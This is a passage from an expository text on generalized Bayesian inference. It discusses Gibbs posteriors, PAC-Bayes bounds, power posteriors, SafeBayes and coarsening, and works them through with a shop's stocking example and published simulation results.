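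The same property makes it possible to remove data. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) studies how to remove a loss's contribution from a posterior. If it is a Gibbs posterior, the analyst multiplies it by $e^{+\eta\ell}$ and normalizes.

Few people object to the batch requirement. Premises 3 and 4 are easier to question, because the two penalties need not be added together and the misfit need not be an average of individual losses. Someone who plans to act on an averaged forecast might prefer to score that forecast directly, which premise 4 excludes.

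McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, reach the same formula from a different requirement. They require that if a problem splits into two independent parts whose losses add, the solution to the whole is the product of the solutions to the parts. Within the same class of divergences, only KL divergence again satisfies this. They don't think the requirement applies to every problem, and they see no special reason to use KL divergence when global constraints, rankings or network effects link the parts.

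### Whether the result is a belief

McAlinn and Takanashi accept the formula but dispute what it means. They separate a belief posterior, which comes from a joint probability model of data and parameters, from a decision posterior, which is a randomized rule for choosing $\theta$. A Gibbs posterior is a belief posterior if and only if

$$A(\theta)=\int e^{-\eta\,\ell(\theta,x)}\,dx$$

is finite and has the same value for every $\theta$. In that case $e^{-\eta\ell}/A$ is a proper likelihood, and the Gibbs posterior is the exact posterior for it.

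The shop's pinball loss passes this test. For a stock of $a$, the integral is $1/(0.9\eta)+1/(0.1\eta)=11.1/\eta$, which doesn't depend on $a$. The corresponding likelihood has an exponential tail on each side of $a$, with 90% of the probability below $a$. At $\eta=1$, it implies that on days when demand is below $a$, the gap averages 10 units, but the true average in the stocking example is 4.4. Passing the test only means that some likelihood would lead to the same posterior, and the shop has no reason to believe that likelihood is correct.

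Other losses do not correspond to any likelihood. Wang and Martin (2019), in *Model-free posterior inference on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, estimate the probability $\theta$ that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The usual model assumes that some transformation makes both sets of scores normal, and they show that this assumption can fail for a support vector machine. Their loss for each pair of cases is $(\theta-1)^2$ if the classifier ranks the pair correctly and $\theta^2$ if it doesn't. The sum of $e^{-\ell}$ over these two outcomes changes with $\theta$, from 1.56 at $\theta=0.5$ to 1.37 at $\theta=1$, so no likelihood for the ranking of a pair corresponds to this loss.

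Adding a constant $c$ to the loss leaves the posterior unchanged but multiplies the normalizing constant $Z$ by $e^{-\eta c}$. If two analysts compare models by $Z$, as Bayesians do with the evidence $p(x)$, they can disagree about which model the data favour even when their Gibbs posteriors are identical. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing predictive scores instead. They also point out that someone who judged randomized rules purely by expected loss would put all the probability on the best $\theta$. The Gibbs posterior is spread out only because its objective also penalizes moving away from the prior.

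Bissiri and colleagues can reply that the posterior represents beliefs about a well-defined unknown, the minimizer of expected loss. This reply establishes what the beliefs are about but not how strong they should be, which depends on the scale of the loss.

### The scale of the loss

A probability density has to integrate to one, which fixes the scale of a log-likelihood. As Jewson notes, a loss has no such constraint. If the shop switches from dollars to cents, its losses become 100 times larger. The best stock stays the same, but with the same $\eta$ the posterior becomes about ten times narrower.

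In the classifier example, a poorly chosen scale can make the posterior much too narrow. With 50 positive and 50 negative cases, there are 2,500 pairs. If each pair counts once with $\eta=1$, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.014. But for a classifier that ranks cases at random, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.058 across samples, because the 2,500 pairs come from only 100 cases. Wang and Martin therefore tune the learning rate so that their intervals have the right coverage.

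Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge that the scale of the loss needs calibrating and offer several ways to do it. In one example, they cluster 16 southern US states by their Republican vote in 18 presidential elections. Tightening one tolerance from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the learning rate from 0.0036 to 0.0012. They describe the rate as "quite stable", but the change divides the loss's contribution to the log odds between any two clusterings by three.

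The learning rate $\eta$ affects the centre of the posterior much less than its spread. *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier, 2019) proves that, for smooth parametric forecasting models, the posterior concentrates on the same best forecast whenever $\eta$ approaches a positive, finite limit. A poor choice of $\eta$ therefore does more damage to intervals than to decisions made with plenty of data.

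Luo, Stephens and colleagues (2021), in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification*, take the difficulty as a reason to use a different method. They add that a Gibbs posterior can give invalid intervals for individual parameters when there are several. The simplest version of their alternative is the Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random weights for the observations and finds the $\theta$ that minimizes the weighted loss. Rescaling the loss doesn't change the minimizer, so the method needs no learning rate. But the prior is now on the whole distribution of the data, which makes it harder to include an opinion about $\theta$ itself.

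### A loss fixed in advance

The batch property also requires the analyst to choose a loss before updating. Suppose the shop has built a Gibbs posterior for the 0.9 quantile, and then the cost of a missing unit falls from nine times that of a surplus unit to four times. The shop now needs the 0.8 quantile, but the old posterior contains little information about it, so the shop has to go back to the raw data. An exact posterior for a correct model would still work, because only the final minimization involves the loss.

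Choosing the learning rate from the data causes a similar problem. If the analyst uses one value of $\eta$ after the first batch and another after the second, a sequential update gives the batches different weights, while a single update gives them the same weight.

Some methods use a loss that depends on the prior, so the loss for a second batch of data changes after updating on the first. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) handles this case by requiring losses to add up only when each uses the current posterior as its prior. The paper concedes that this gives the discussion "a circular feeling", because the update helps define the loss that is supposed to justify it.

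### A guarantee without beliefs

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC means "probably approximately correct") provides a second justification, which avoids the question of belief. It bounds the loss on new data when $\theta$ is drawn from some distribution.

Write $R(\theta)$ for the expected loss on a new observation and $R_n(\theta)=L_n(\theta)/n$ for the average loss on the data. Suppose that the observations are independent, all losses lie between 0 and 1, and the analyst fixed the prior and $\eta$ in advance. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every distribution $q$ satisfies

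$$\mathbb E_q[R(\theta)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_q[R_n(\theta)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta n}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

Bounds of this type go back to work by Catoni in the early 2000s. The proof takes three steps:

1. For a single $\theta$, Hoeffding's inequality says that $e^{\eta n(R-R_n)}$ is at most $e^{\eta^2n/8}$ on average over data sets.
2. The same holds after averaging over the prior, which doesn't depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, the prior average is then at most $e^{\eta^2n/8}/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
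3. The identity used to derive the Gibbs posterior implies that $\mathbb E_q[h]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le\log\mathbb E_p[e^h]$ for any function $h$. Setting $h=\eta n(R-R_n)$ and rearranging gives the bound.

With 1,000 observations, $\eta=0.2$, $\delta=0.05$ and a KL divergence of 3, the expected loss is at most 0.055 above the average loss on the data.

The bound holds for every $q$ at once, so the analyst can choose the $q$ that minimizes the right-hand side. Only $\mathbb E_q[R_n]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)/(\eta n)$ depends on $q$, and the Gibbs posterior minimizes it. The argument uses no likelihood, and the prior can be any distribution chosen before seeing the data. For pinball loss, the posterior mean does at least as well as a random draw does on average, because the loss is convex in the stock. Before using the bound, the shop would have to cap demand and stock, since its losses are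 otherwise unbounded.

Bissiri and colleagues regard this as complementary to their own argument, because a small upper bound on the loss doesn't make the minimizer a belief. For someone who only wants good decisions, the bound may matter more than whether the minimizer is a belief.

Its main weakness is that it can be loose, since even with the best $\eta$ the gap shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives conditions for a faster rate of $1/n$. The main one is that the variance of the excess loss, the loss of $\theta$ minus that of the best parameter $\theta^*$, is at most a constant times its mean.

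Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, make the effect of model complexity explicit. Under a similar condition with constant $L$, and for small enough $\eta$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_\eta}[R(\theta)-R(\theta^*)]\;\le\;\frac{2}{(1-\eta L/2)\,\eta n}\Big[\lambda\log n+\log\frac2\delta+C\Big].$$

The number $\lambda$, called the real log canonical threshold, measures how quickly the prior probability of near-optimal parameters vanishes as the tolerance shrinks. In a regular model it is half the number of parameters. It can be much smaller if many parameter settings give the same predictions, as in neural networks.

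For example, suppose we fill in a 1,000 × 20 table of true rank 2 by multiplying a 1,000 × 10 matrix by a 10 × 20 one. The two factors have 10,200 entries in total, and $\lambda$ is only 1,090, compared with 5,100 for half the number of entries. This saving applies only to the $\log n$ term. The bound for $C$ here is proportional to $10^2\times1{,}020$ times a logarithmic factor, and could outweigh the $\log n$ term at any realistic sample size.

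Wang and Yang also show that for a ReLU neural network, $\lambda$ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. The bound assumes the fitted network can represent the true function, so it doesn't cover the misspecified case.

### Evidence that fitting the task helps

Jiang and Tanner show the benefit in a constructed example. A predictor $x$ equals 1 or −1 with probability 0.125 each and 0 otherwise, and the label is 1 exactly when $x$ isn't 0. Logistic regression can't represent this pattern. The logistic model closest to the truth in KL divergence gives every case a 25% chance of having label 1, so it always predicts 0 and is wrong 25% of the time. But the same family contains a rule that predicts 1 when $x>0.7$, which is wrong only 12.5% of the time. A Gibbs posterior based on classification error puts more weight on such rules.

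They also show that using the right loss doesn't guarantee a low error rate. In another example with many more predictors than observations, each observation gives information about only one coefficient. If the prior treats the coefficients as independent and symmetric around zero, the Gibbs posterior has an error rate of at least $0.5(1-n/K)$ for $n$ observations and $K$ predictors. With 100 observations and 10,000 predictors, this bound is 49.5%, even though a perfect rule exists. The remedy is a prior that selects a few variables.

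Loaiza-Maya and colleagues carried out a more thorough test on simulated financial returns. The true process had changing volatility and a skewed distribution. They fitted three model families:

- ARCH(1), which predicts volatility from the previous return and assumes normal errors.
- GARCH(1,1), which also uses the previous volatility.
- A mixture of a GARCH model and an ARCH model with skewed errors.

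They updated each one with the ordinary likelihood and with several scoring rules, starting from 500 observations and making 2,000 one-day-ahead forecasts. The tail scores below measure accuracy only in the top or bottom 10% of returns, and higher scores are better.

| Model family | Top tail, exact posterior | Top tail, focused | Bottom tail, exact posterior | Bottom tail, focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
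| ARCH(1) | −0.2745 | −0.2397 | −0.4089 | −0.3943 |
| GARCH(1,1) | −0.2747 | −0.2347 | −0.3941 | −0.3838 |
| Mixture | −0.2447 | −0.2406 | −0.3898 | −0.3871 |

Updating with the score for a tail improved the forecasts of that tail in all six comparisons. In the top tail, the gain was about as large for GARCH as for ARCH, although GARCH describes volatility better. Neither model allows for skewness, which is what distorts the top tail. The gain in that tail nearly disappeared for the mixture, which does allow for skewness.

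Forecasts scored worse when the update focused on the wrong part of the distribution. With the ARCH model, updating on the top tail lowered the score for the bottom tail from −0.41 to −1.42 and the overall log score from −1.36 to −3.01.

Their results on real data were similar. On 23,000 annual series from the M4 forecasting competition, they updated a standard exponential smoothing model with a score for prediction intervals, one of the competition's criteria. The updated model almost always beat the same model fitted by maximum likelihood, and on many series it also beat the four methods that had ranked best in the competition.

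The posterior may contribute little to these gains. Loaiza-Maya and colleagues prove that in large samples their forecasts match those obtained by choosing the parameter that scored best on past data. The evidence therefore mainly supports changing the criterion. A distribution over parameters should matter more when data are scarce or prior information is good.

*Loss-Based Variational Bayes Prediction* (2021) fits the same kind of posterior by variational inference. It predicts that when the model is wrong, the resulting forecasts will often beat likelihood-based ones under the chosen score. The approximation should do little harm in large samples if the exact and variational posteriors concentrate on the same parameter, as Wang and Blei showed for ordinary variational inference.

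*Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance* (2022) points out that the "loss" in both of these methods is a proper scoring rule for forecasts. Such a rule is close to a decision loss only if it matches the decision.

A loss can also help even if it doesn't match any decision. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses a loss that gives less weight to outliers. Its method chooses where to take measurements to locate two hidden signal sources. In an illustration with some corrupted readings, standard Bayesian design failed to find both sources, but the Gibbs version found them. Across the paper's experiments, the Gibbs version performed about as well as the standard method when the model was right and usually better when it was wrong.

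### Pinball loss applied to the stock

The shop can drop its model of demand and treat the stock level $a$ as the parameter. With the pinball loss $\ell$ and a wide prior $N(0,100)$ on $a$, its posterior is

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid y)\;\propto\;p(a)\,\exp\Big\{-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(a,y_i)\Big\}.$$

The posterior concentrates at the right order, 3.84, and its centre is close to the 0.9 quantile of past demand. The curvature of the expected loss at its minimum is the density of demand at 3.84, $0.1755/3=0.0585$, so the posterior variance is about $1/(0.0585\,\eta n)$. After 100 days with $\eta=1$, the posterior standard deviation is 0.41, and the centre varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.51.

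The resulting orders are about as good as those of the learned rule without a penalty, which finds the same quantile. The Gibbs posterior adds a prior on the stock level and a distribution around the estimated level. These additions would help most in the first few weeks.

The shop could instead keep the model $N(\theta,1)$ and use the pinball loss to learn $\theta$, as in focused prediction. The loss of $\theta$ would then be the loss from stocking the model's 0.9 quantile, $\theta+1.28$. The posterior would concentrate at $\theta=2.56$, and the forecast would approach $N(2.56,1)$. Its 0.9 quantile is 3.84, which is the right order. But the forecast would put average demand at 2.56 when it is 0, and a manager who used it to plan staffing or revenue would be badly misled. Focused prediction scores low outside the tail for the same reason.

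### The price when the model is right

Dropping the model throws away information if the model is correct. If demand follows $N(\theta,1)$, the model-based order is the sample mean plus a constant, so its variance is $1/n$.

For the Gibbs order, we need the large-sample variance of a loss minimizer, which has the same sandwich form as before: the variance of the loss's slope, divided by $n$ times the squared curvature. The slope of the pinball loss with respect to the stock is 0.1 on days when demand falls short of it and −0.9 on days when demand exceeds it. At the right stock, these have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the slope averages zero and has variance

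$$0.9\times0.1^2+0.1\times0.9^2=0.09 .$$

The curvature is the density of demand at the right stock, 0.1755. The variance of the Gibbs order is therefore

$$\frac{0.09}{0.1755^2\,n}=\frac{2.92}{n},$$

about three times that of the model-based order. The shop would need nearly three times as many days of data to do equally well.

A slightly wrong model can be the better choice when data are limited. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1. The right stock is then 1.41, so the model-based order is too low by about 0.13 in the long run. The model-based order has variance $1.21/n$, and the Gibbs order has variance $3.54/n$. Their mean squared errors are equal when $2.33/n=0.128^2$, at about $n=142$ days.

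Comparing expected losses gives a more accurate figure. If the order is roughly normal with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the gap between the next day's demand and the order is also roughly normal, with variance $\sigma^2+v$. The earlier formula for the expected loss then applies with $\sqrt{\sigma^2+v}$ in place of $\sigma$ and $z=m/\sqrt{\sigma^2+v}$. This calculation includes the parameter uncertainty in the shop's forecast and the higher cost of ordering too little. The two orders have equal expected losses at about 135 days.

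| True standard deviation | Days of data | Regret, model-based order | Regret, Gibbs order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0009 | 0.0026 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 0.0023 | 0.0028 |
| 1.1 | 135 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 1.1 | 500 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.008 |

After 100 days, using the Gibbs posterior instead of the model raises this shop's regret by 0.0017 if the model is right and lowers it by about 0.26 if the true standard deviation is 3. The Gibbs posterior is therefore a good safeguard for this shop. A shop that has only a few months of data and is confident that the standard deviation it assumes is within 10% of the truth should still prefer the model.

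Under a correct model, the Gibbs posterior loses more precision when the decision depends on rarer events. If a missing unit cost 99 times as much as a surplus one, the shop would need the 0.99 quantile, and the Gibbs order would have 14 times the variance of the model-based order. In 100 days of data, demand would exceed the right stock on only about one day. The problem is worse for the plant's operator. With no meltdowns on record, running the plant has never caused a loss, so a Gibbs posterior built from past losses would favour running it.

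## Raising the likelihood to a power: tempered and safe Bayes

An analyst who wants to keep a doubtful model can give the data less weight instead of replacing the likelihood with a loss. The power posterior with learning rate $\eta>0$ is

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid x)=\frac{p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)^\eta}{\int p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)^\eta\,d\theta}.$$

Raising the likelihood to the power $\eta$ gives the Gibbs posterior for the loss $-\log p(x_i\mid\theta)$. At $\eta=1$ it is the exact posterior, and as $\eta$ approaches 0 it approaches the prior. Most work uses $\eta$ below 1. Jewson explains that this is mainly to guard against overconfidence.

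Since the decision loss plays no part, tempering can improve a decision only by producing a better distribution over $\theta$.

### Fewer effective observations

In the stocking example, the power posterior after $n$ days is normal, with the variance $1/(\eta n+0.01)$ given earlier and mean $\eta n\bar x/(\eta n+0.01)$. This is the exact posterior the shop would get from $\eta n$ days with the same average demand. At $\eta=0.1$, 100 days count as 10, but the average still comes from all 100, so it is as accurate as before.

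The table shows what happens to the order when average demand is zero. The right stock is 3.84.

| $\eta$ | Stock after 100 days | Regret after 100 days | Stock after 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.264 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.34 | 0.251 | 1.29 |
| 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.158 | 1.34 |
| 1/870 | 3.84 | 0 | 1.75 |

Dividing the weight of the data by ten lowers the regret by only 5%. To reach 3.84 after 100 days, the forecast needs a variance of 9. The model contributes 1, so the posterior for $\theta$ must contribute the other 8, which requires $1/(100\eta)=8$, or $\eta=1/800$. Including the prior changes this to about 1/870.

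With that value the forecast is exactly right, but the posterior for $\theta$ is too wide. Its standard deviation is 2.8, while the average of 100 days has a standard error of 0.3. The solution is also temporary, because after 1,000 days the same $\eta$ gives a stock of 1.75.

Tempering only multiplies the exponent in the posterior odds by $\eta$, so for any fixed $\eta$ the exponent still grows in proportion to $n$. In a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, the power posterior therefore normally concentrates on the same KL-closest parameter as the exact posterior, but more slowly. To keep the forecast wide, the shop would have to lower $\eta$ in proportion to $1/n$.

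### A regression that easy observations make worse

The case for tempering is stronger when the exact posterior concentrates slowly around the KL-closest parameter. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed an example with ordinary linear regression. Their models predict $Y$ from the first $p$ covariates, where $p$ runs from 0 to 50, and assume normal noise with constant variance. The priors are conventional: normal for the coefficients, inverse-gamma for the noise variance, and a prior on $p$ that favours small models. Standard Bayes averages over all 51 models.

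In the correctly specified version, the covariates are independent standard normal variables and

$$Y=0.1\,(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\,1/40).$$

In the misspecified version, each observation has a probability of 1/2 of being "easy", with every covariate and $Y$ equal to zero. Otherwise, it comes from the equation above, but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance is again 1/40. The models still contain the true regression function, and only their assumption of constant noise variance is wrong. There are no outliers, and the easy points lie exactly on the line that the method should learn.

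The lowest achievable expected squared error is 0.025 in both versions. On correctly specified data, standard Bayes did very well by every measure, and SafeBayes, which chooses $\eta$ from the data, was slightly worse. On misspecified data, standard Bayes put most of its probability on models with far too many covariates and underestimated its squared error. In a longer version of the work, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that the error of standard Bayes was about three times the optimum until the sample reached 100. SafeBayes did far better, with $\eta$ close to 0.4 in most runs at a sample size of 100. It needed about twice as many observations as in the correctly specified version to reach a given error, as we would expect when half of the observations carry almost no information.

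Allowing up to 100 covariates made almost no difference to standard Bayes when the model was correct, but delayed its recovery when the model was wrong. Standard Bayes eventually recovered in both cases, as the concentration results for finite-dimensional models predict. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many covariates, but they don't prove this. Grünwald and Langford proved a similar inconsistency in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem.

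A companion example shows how much the easy points harm the fit. The data are 100 observations, the covariates are polynomials, and the true function is zero everywhere. About half of the observations are at $(0,0)$, exactly on the true function. Standard Bayes fits a curve with large swings to the full data, but it predicts very well when fitted only to the observations that are not at $(0,0)$.

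Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be "evil". In their further tests, the effect shrinks but persists if the easy points have some noise of their own. It disappears under one published prior but returns when the share of easy points increases, and it is absent if the analyst fixes the noise variance well above 1/40. The model-selection criteria AIC and BIC and various forms of cross-validation also had serious trouble with these data, so the problem isn't confined to Bayesian methods.

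In a second experiment, they used a single model with all 50 covariates. With their prior, the posterior mean of the coefficients is then

$$\Big(X^\top X+\tfrac1\eta I\Big)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ is now the matrix of covariates. This is the ridge regression estimate with penalty $1/\eta$, so a smaller $\eta$ shrinks the coefficients more. Standard Bayes again did badly on the misspecified data. SafeBayes had the smaller error even when the model was correct, because the prior allowed for much larger coefficients than the true ones. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the true coefficients from the prior, standard Bayes was at least as good. A gain from tempering can therefore come from an unsuitable prior as well as from a wrong likelihood.

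### A mixture that beats every single model

The regression models fail in this way because their averaged forecast is better than any single model's. Barron showed in 1998 that the total log loss of the posterior predictive distribution can exceed that of the KL-closest parameter only slightly, even when the model is wrong. In this experiment the bound on the excess is roughly $3\log n$ nats, or 14 nats over 100 observations. A posterior can stay within this bound by concentrating near the KL-closest parameter, or by mixing parameters that forecast poorly individually but well together.

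The large models fit the sample closely, so their estimates of the noise variance are too small. At the easy points they all predict a value near zero, so the forecast averaged over them is narrow. Elsewhere their regression functions differ, which makes the averaged forecast wider. The mixture can therefore approximate the uneven noise that no single model in the family can represent.

Such a mixture forecast can have a good log loss and a bad squared error. Suppose its variance is 0.0025 at the easy points and 0.025 elsewhere, and away from the easy points its mean is off by 0.22, which adds 0.05 to the squared error there. The KL-closest model has the right mean and a variance of 0.025 everywhere. Relative to this model, the mixture gains $\tfrac12\log10=1.15$ nats at each easy point and loses $0.05/(2\times0.025)=1$ nat at each of the others. Its average log loss is lower, but its expected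 squared error is 0.05 instead of 0.025.

For any single regression model with variance $\sigma^2$, the two criteria can't diverge in this way, because

$$\text{expected log loss}=\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

At a given variance, a lower log loss means a lower squared error, but this relationship doesn't apply to mixtures. Standard Bayes is safe here if only the log score matters, but not if decisions depend on the predicted mean.

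Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if some mixture of the models is closer to the truth in KL divergence than every single model. The shop's model is bad in this sense too, since averaging $N(\theta,1)$ over $\theta\sim N(0,8)$ gives exactly $N(0,9)$. But bad misspecification makes the failure possible, not inevitable. The shop has only one parameter to learn, and its posterior becomes narrow within days.

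They call it hypercompression when an averaged forecast beats the best single model on the actual data. The name comes from data compression, where a lower log loss means a shorter code. Hypercompression can also be a sign that the prior or the model is wrong. If both are right, the probability that the averaged forecast beats a parameter drawn from the prior by $K$ nats or more is at most $e^{-K}$. In one run, the averaged forecast was ahead of the best model by more than 30 nats after about 90 observations. If the prior and the model were right, such an event would have a probability below one in ten trillion.

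### When a small enough $\eta$ restores convergence

Convergence returns if $\eta$ satisfies a requirement called the central condition. For every $\theta$,

$$\mathbb E_g\!\left[\left(\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x\mid\theta^*)}\right)^{\!\eta}\right]\le1 ,$$

where $g$ is the true distribution and $\theta^*$ the KL-closest parameter. If the model is correct, the condition holds at $\eta=1$, because $p(x\mid\theta^*)$ is then the true density and the expectation is just the integral of $p(x\mid\theta)$. If the model is wrong, it can fail at 1 and hold at smaller values.

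To see why it helps, define a new family of densities

$$g_\eta(x\mid\theta)=g(x)\left(\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x\mid\theta^*)}\right)^{\!\eta}.$$

Under the central condition, each of these integrates to at most 1. If one integrates to less, we can assign the missing probability to an extra outcome that never occurs. The family is then an ordinary probability model, and it is correctly specified, since $g_\eta(x\mid\theta^*)=g(x)$. In Bayes' rule, the factors that don't involve $\theta$ cancel, leaving $p(x\mid\theta)^\eta$. The power posterior under the wrong model is therefore the exact posterior under a correct one, and the usual convergence theorems apply. Learning is slower by a factor of about $1/\eta$. We can't compute $g_\eta$ without knowing the true distribution $g$, but the argument only requires that $g_\eta$ exists.

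The shop's case can be worked out completely. With $\theta^*=0$, the log ratio for one day's demand is $\theta y-\theta^2/2$. For $y\sim N(0,9)$, the expectation in the central condition is

$$\exp\Big\{\frac{\eta\,\theta^2}{2}\,(9\eta-1)\Big\},$$

which is at most 1 exactly when $\eta\le1/9$. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, prove the general rule for a normal mean. The largest permitted $\eta$ is the model's variance divided by the true variance. It can exceed 1 if the model overstates the noise.

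At $\eta=1/9$ the new family is $N(\theta,9)$, the model the shop should have used. The posterior variance is about $9/n$, the sandwich value, so intervals for $\theta$ have the right coverage. As before, this correction raises the stock after 100 days to only 1.34.

Restoring convergence helps only if the KL-closest model is good for the task. In the regression experiment, that model has the right regression function, so a posterior that concentrates on it also predicts well under squared error. The shop's KL-closest forecast is $N(0,1)$, which has the right mean but the wrong 0.9 quantile. Grünwald and van Ommen recognize this as a separate problem and suggest replacing the likelihood with a loss for the task, which they say only sometimes solves it.

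### The SafeBayes algorithm

The largest safe $\eta$ depends on the unknown true distribution. SafeBayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, looks for a suitable value by testing how well each $\eta$ would have predicted the data in sequence:

1. Choose a grid of learning rates. The main experiment used 25 values, $1,\,2^{-1/3},\,2^{-2/3},\dots,2^{-8}$.
2. For each $\eta$ and each observation $i$, compute the power posterior from the first $i-1$ observations.
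3. Record the average log loss on observation $i$ when $\theta$ is a random draw from that posterior, $\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta}[-\log p(x_i\mid\theta)]$.
4. Add up these losses over all observations.
5. Pick the $\eta$ with the smallest total, or the largest such $\eta$ if there is a tie.

The order of the logarithm and the average in step 3 is essential. A more conventional Bayesian would score the averaged forecast, $-\log\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta}[p(x_i\mid\theta)]$. This score is low when hypercompression occurs, so minimizing it tends to give an $\eta$ near 1, where the posterior is bad. Step 3 instead averages the losses of individual parameters, so the total is small only if most of the posterior probability lies on parameters that predict well by themselves. Choosing $\eta$ by its marginal likelihood, a common way to set the ridge penalty, also failed on the misspecified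 data.

A second version of the algorithm scores the single model at the posterior mean of the parameters. In the main experiments, neither version was consistently better.

Grünwald's convergence theorem for the original version requires a prior with enough probability near the KL-closest parameter and a bound on the ratio between the densities that any two parameters give to the same observation. Normal models have no such bound. The theorem applies to the average of the posteriors at all sample sizes up to $n$, not to the final posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the averaging is needed only for the proof, and averaging gave SafeBayes no consistent advantage in their experiments.

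For the shop, SafeBayes would not find the critical value of 1/9. The loss in step 3, leaving out a constant, is

$$\tfrac12\,(y_i-m_{i-1})^2+\tfrac12\,v_{i-1},$$

where $m_{i-1}$ and $v_{i-1}$ are the posterior mean and variance from the earlier days. The prior is so wide that $\eta$ barely affects the mean, while a larger $\eta$ always lowers the variance. SafeBayes therefore chooses $\eta=1$ in practically every sample. This fits the experience of Grünwald and van Ommen, who found that this version did poorly in models with a fixed variance because its choice depends on the variance assumed. In their main experiment the models learn the variance, which avoids the difficulty.

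### Generalized linear models

De Heide and colleagues extend the theory to generalized linear models, which include logistic regression and Poisson regression for counts. They prove that the central condition holds for some positive $\eta$ under three assumptions:

- The function that turns the linear predictor into a mean has a bounded derivative, and the means stay within a bounded interval inside the permitted range. Limiting the size of the coefficients and covariates usually ensures this.
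- Large values of the outcome are exponentially rare. This holds automatically in classification.
- The model contains the true conditional mean. The rest of the noise distribution can be badly wrong.

If the model has $d$ coefficients and $\eta$ is below the critical value $\bar\eta$, a squared distance between the posterior's draws and the KL-closest parameter then shrinks at a rate of $(d/n)\log n$, as it would under a correct model. The bound contains the factor $\eta/(\bar\eta-\eta)$, which equals 1 at half the critical value and grows without limit as $\eta$ approaches $\bar\eta$. The third assumption excludes many practical errors, such as a missing interaction between covariates. De Heide and colleagues suspect that the central condition often holds without this assumption, but leave this for later work.

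Their simulations again set roughly half of the observations to zero. In Grünwald and van Ommen's original setting, standard Bayes had succeeded with a lasso prior, which favours small coefficients. With 201 trigonometric functions as covariates, standard Bayes failed with both the lasso prior and the horseshoe, a popular prior for problems with few relevant covariates. With both priors, the squared error at first grew as data accumulated. SafeBayes with the lasso prior avoided this. In a logistic regression with 25 covariates, a fixed $\eta$ of 0.125 gave a substantially lower log loss than $\eta=1$.

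They also predicted daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and nitrogen dioxide levels in London from the time and date. SafeBayes chose an $\eta$ below 1 for both.

| Mean squared error | Horseshoe | Standard Bayesian lasso | SafeBayes lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, °C² | 6.53 | 6.16 | 6.04 |
| London, ppm² | 1169 | 1201 | 1142 |

SafeBayes had the lowest error on both data sets, but it improved on the standard lasso by only 2% and 5%. These gains are much smaller than those in simulations designed to make standard Bayes fail. SafeBayes also takes a lot of computation, because it requires a new posterior for every observation and every $\eta$ on the grid. With 100 observations and 25 learning rates, it requires 2,500 posteriors.

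### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, arrive at a power posterior from a different starting point. They assume the model describes an ideal data set, and that the recorded data are a slightly distorted copy of it. Their coarsened posterior therefore conditions on the ideal data being close to the recorded data, rather than equal to them as in standard Bayesian inference.

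In the shop's model the calculation is short. Let $\bar X$ be the average of the ideal data, which follows $N(\theta,1/n)$, and let $\bar x$ be the recorded average. Measure the distance between them by the KL divergence between the corresponding normal distributions, $d=(\bar X-\bar x)^2/2$. The shop doesn't know how large the distortion can be, so it gives the maximum distance an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. A distance of $d$ is then acceptable with probability $e^{-\alpha d}$. Averaging this over $\bar X$ gives a likelihood for $\theta$ that is normal with variance

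$$\frac1n+\frac1\alpha .$$

The power posterior's likelihood has variance $1/(\eta n)$, and the two agree when

$$\eta=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}.$$

For other models the same power gives an approximation. The effective sample size is $\eta n=\alpha n/(\alpha+n)$, which never exceeds $\alpha$, so the coarsened posterior eventually stops narrowing as more data arrive. This makes sense if a systematic distortion affects all the data, because collecting more data doesn't reduce the distortion.

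With $\alpha=10$, the shop's data never count for more than 10 days, and the stock settles at 1.34. Keeping it at 3.84 would require $\alpha=0.115$, so that the shop's entire history counts for about a ninth of a day. If the shop knew its specification error, a KL divergence of 2.90, and set the average tolerance $1/\alpha$ to that value, the stock would settle at 2.50 and the regret would fall from 0.265 to 0.06. But a shop that knew how wrong its model was could probably correct the variance directly.

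It is also partly luck that coarsening moves the order in the right direction. Coarsening always widens the forecast, and a wider forecast leads this shop to order more, as it should here. If the model's variance were too large, coarsening would move the order further from the right one.

### Whether $\eta$ matters for prediction

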